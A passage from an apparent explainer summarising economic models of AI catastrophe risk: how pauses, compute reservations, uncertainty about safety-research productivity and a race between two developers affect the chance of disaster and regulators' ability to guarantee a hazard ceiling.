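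In Gan's simulations, slowing AI development can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research produces no protection in the meantime. In that case, a rule that reserves minimum shares of compute (chips and the power to run them) for customers and safety research, leaving less for building stronger models, raises the chance by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring developers to use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the systems in use are most dangerous.

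Some pauses help even without useful research. In the simulations, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points because compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. These results assume that the risk from progress doesn't depend on its speed. Gan notes that if rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous, catching up quickly after a pause could increase the risk.

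### Guaranteeing a limit on danger

Delay is usually worthwhile because of the safety research it allows, but nobody knows how much protection that research provides. Gan asks whether a regulator can still promise that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that each level of capability will arrive by a set deadline. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from overtaking.

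His numerical scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 a month, even if development had stopped. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so safety research has to divide the hazard by about 57, which means halving it 5.8 times.

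Let a be the productivity of safety research, where 1 is the value that Gan fitted to his scenario. At a productivity of 1, devoting all compute to safety halves the hazard every 2.9 months. The necessary research then takes at least 17.2 months. At other productivities it takes 17.2/a months, and only 30 are available, so productivity has to be at least

17.2/30 ≈ 0.57.

A guarantee has to hold at every productivity the regulator can't rule out, so only the lowest one matters. A regulator who is sure that productivity, a, is 1 can make both promises. One who thinks a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 can't, although the average is the same, and still couldn't if the chance of 0.5 were only one in a hundred. If a were equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the regulator could make both promises. A spread makes the guarantee harder only if it lowers the bottom of the range. The maxmin model uses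 the same worst-case reasoning.

The figure of 0.57 is optimistic, because a developer that puts all its compute into safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore describes a policy that achieves both aims if productivity is at least 0.69. The developer does only safety research for 12 months, then follows the original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Gan's results don't show whether any policy can achieve both aims when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

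At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the fitted scenario at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below 1, a version with 7.5 months of initial research is enough. Customers then lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value, and the risk is also about 8 per cent when productivity is 1. Evidence that rules out the worst possibilities can therefore justify a less restrictive policy, even if it doesn't change the average estimate.

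If a regulator dropped the deadline and kept only the ceiling, low productivity would cause more delay instead of a broken commitment. The minimum research time, 17.2/a months, is convex in productivity a, so uncertainty about a raises the average time. If a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the minimum is either 34 or 11 months, and the average is 23 months, compared with 17 when a is known to be 1. Under rules that fix how developers divide their compute, productivity doesn't affect the dates, but uncertainty about it makes the level of risk uncertain.

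These numbers all rest on judgments, mainly the AI Futures Project's, and Gan says they are not estimates. To fit the productivity, he took the group's view that a strict regulatory regime would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, and assumed that this regime was equivalent to a 12-month pause. If the full-speed period is 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.50, but the full version of the policy reduces five-year services by 43 per cent. The policy also relies on early research protecting later models. If half of the knowledge from that research stopped being useful as models advanced, the minimum productivity would rise above 1.

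### The value of the last unit of safety research

A planner who wants the lowest expected hazard, not a guarantee, has to average over every possible productivity. Let S be the amount of safety research, measured so that it produces S units of knowledge when a is 1. Research then multiplies the hazard by e^(−aS), and one more unit lowers it at a rate proportional to

a·e^(−aS).

The second derivative with respect to a is S(aS − 2)·e^(−aS). Apart from the fixed factor S, it has the same form as the second derivative of m·e^(−m), the function for a persistent hazard, so the threshold is again 2. A spread in productivity lowers the marginal benefit of research when aS is below 2 and raises it when aS is above 2. Each halving of the hazard adds about 0.69 to aS, so Gan's 5.8 halvings bring it to about 4, well above the threshold.

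The table compares a case where productivity is known to be 1 with a case where it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Hazards are expressed as shares of the hazard before any research.

| Research done, S | Marginal reduction, sure → unsure | Remaining hazard, sure → unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 → 0.319 | 0.368 → 0.415 |
| 4.05 | 0.017 → 0.035 | 0.017 → 0.067 |

Near the start, uncertainty about how productive research is makes the next unit of research less valuable. Once enough research has been done to meet Gan's ceiling at a productivity of 1, uncertainty doubles the value of the next unit. By then, almost no hazard remains if research is productive, so continuing helps mainly if research has worked badly and the danger is still large.

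But the spread in productivity has also raised the average remaining hazard almost fourfold. To separate the two effects, we can compare the unsure planner with one who has done the same research and is certain that 0.067 of the hazard remains, which requires a productivity of 0.67. The marginal benefit is 0.045 for the certain planner and 0.035 for the unsure one. The higher average hazard therefore accounts for the whole increase in marginal benefit, and the spread around that average lowers the benefit, as it did for a persistent hazard.

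### When developers are racing

So far, a single planner has decided what to do. Tan considers two developers, each of which can deploy a powerful AI first. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V, of which the follower gets a share s. Otherwise, both suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: sπV − (1 − π)D.

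A developer wants to lead once the first payoff is larger than the second. The loss is the same in both, so it cancels, and the developer deploys as soon as V exceeds

I/[(1 − 2s)π].

A planner who cares about both developers counts the loss twice and so waits until V exceeds [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. The table gives our own figures for a cost of 10 and no prize for the follower. The middle column is for a developer with no rival, which deploys when its own expected payoff is positive.

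| | Deploys in a race above | Deploys without a rival above | Planner deploys above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of safety, loss of 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Loss equally likely to be 0 or 200 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Loss of 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 50% chance of safety, loss of 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |

In Tan's model, everyone is risk neutral and payoffs are linear in the loss from a catastrophe, D, so uncertainty about the size of D doesn't change anyone's decision if its average stays the same. A higher average loss makes the planner wait for a larger prize but doesn't affect a developer in the race. A lower chance of safety affects the developer, who wins no prize if the system is unsafe, but it affects the planner far more. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range in which a developer deploys despite an expected loss, and shows that this range widens as D grows.

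The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If waiting would lead the rival to wait too, the developer could avoid the loss by waiting. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the expected harm is larger than the advantage of being first. He sees their model as describing the choice before a race starts, and his own as describing a race already under way.

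The loss also matters if a developer thinks its system is safer than its rival's, but a larger loss then encourages earlier deployment. Suppose a developer puts its chance of safety at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70. With a loss of 100, going first appears to prevent 10 of expected harm, which covers the whole cost of deploying, so the developer would deploy even for no prize. News that the catastrophe would be worse could therefore make this developer deploy sooner, even though it should make a regulator more cautious.

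A regulator can try to change the payoffs. If the leader alone faces an additional penalty of 2D when the system is unsafe, its threshold rises to the planner's. Tan proposes collecting the penalty before deployment, because nobody could collect it after an extinction, but he accepts that no company could put up enough money to cover an extinction. Sharing the prize has a similar effect. In the first row of the table, giving the follower 40 per cent of the prize would raise the threshold in a race from 12.5 to 62.5.

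Tan doesn't model learning about the danger, but he argues that fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting. A wider spread can make a regulator want to wait for evidence, as in the earlier examples of irreversible deployment, but a developer in a race would lose the prize by waiting. Tan suggests that reliable monitoring could make the leader willing to wait again by letting it see that its rival is still far behind. But monitoring could also cause a last-minute rush once a lagging developer learns that the leader is about to deploy.
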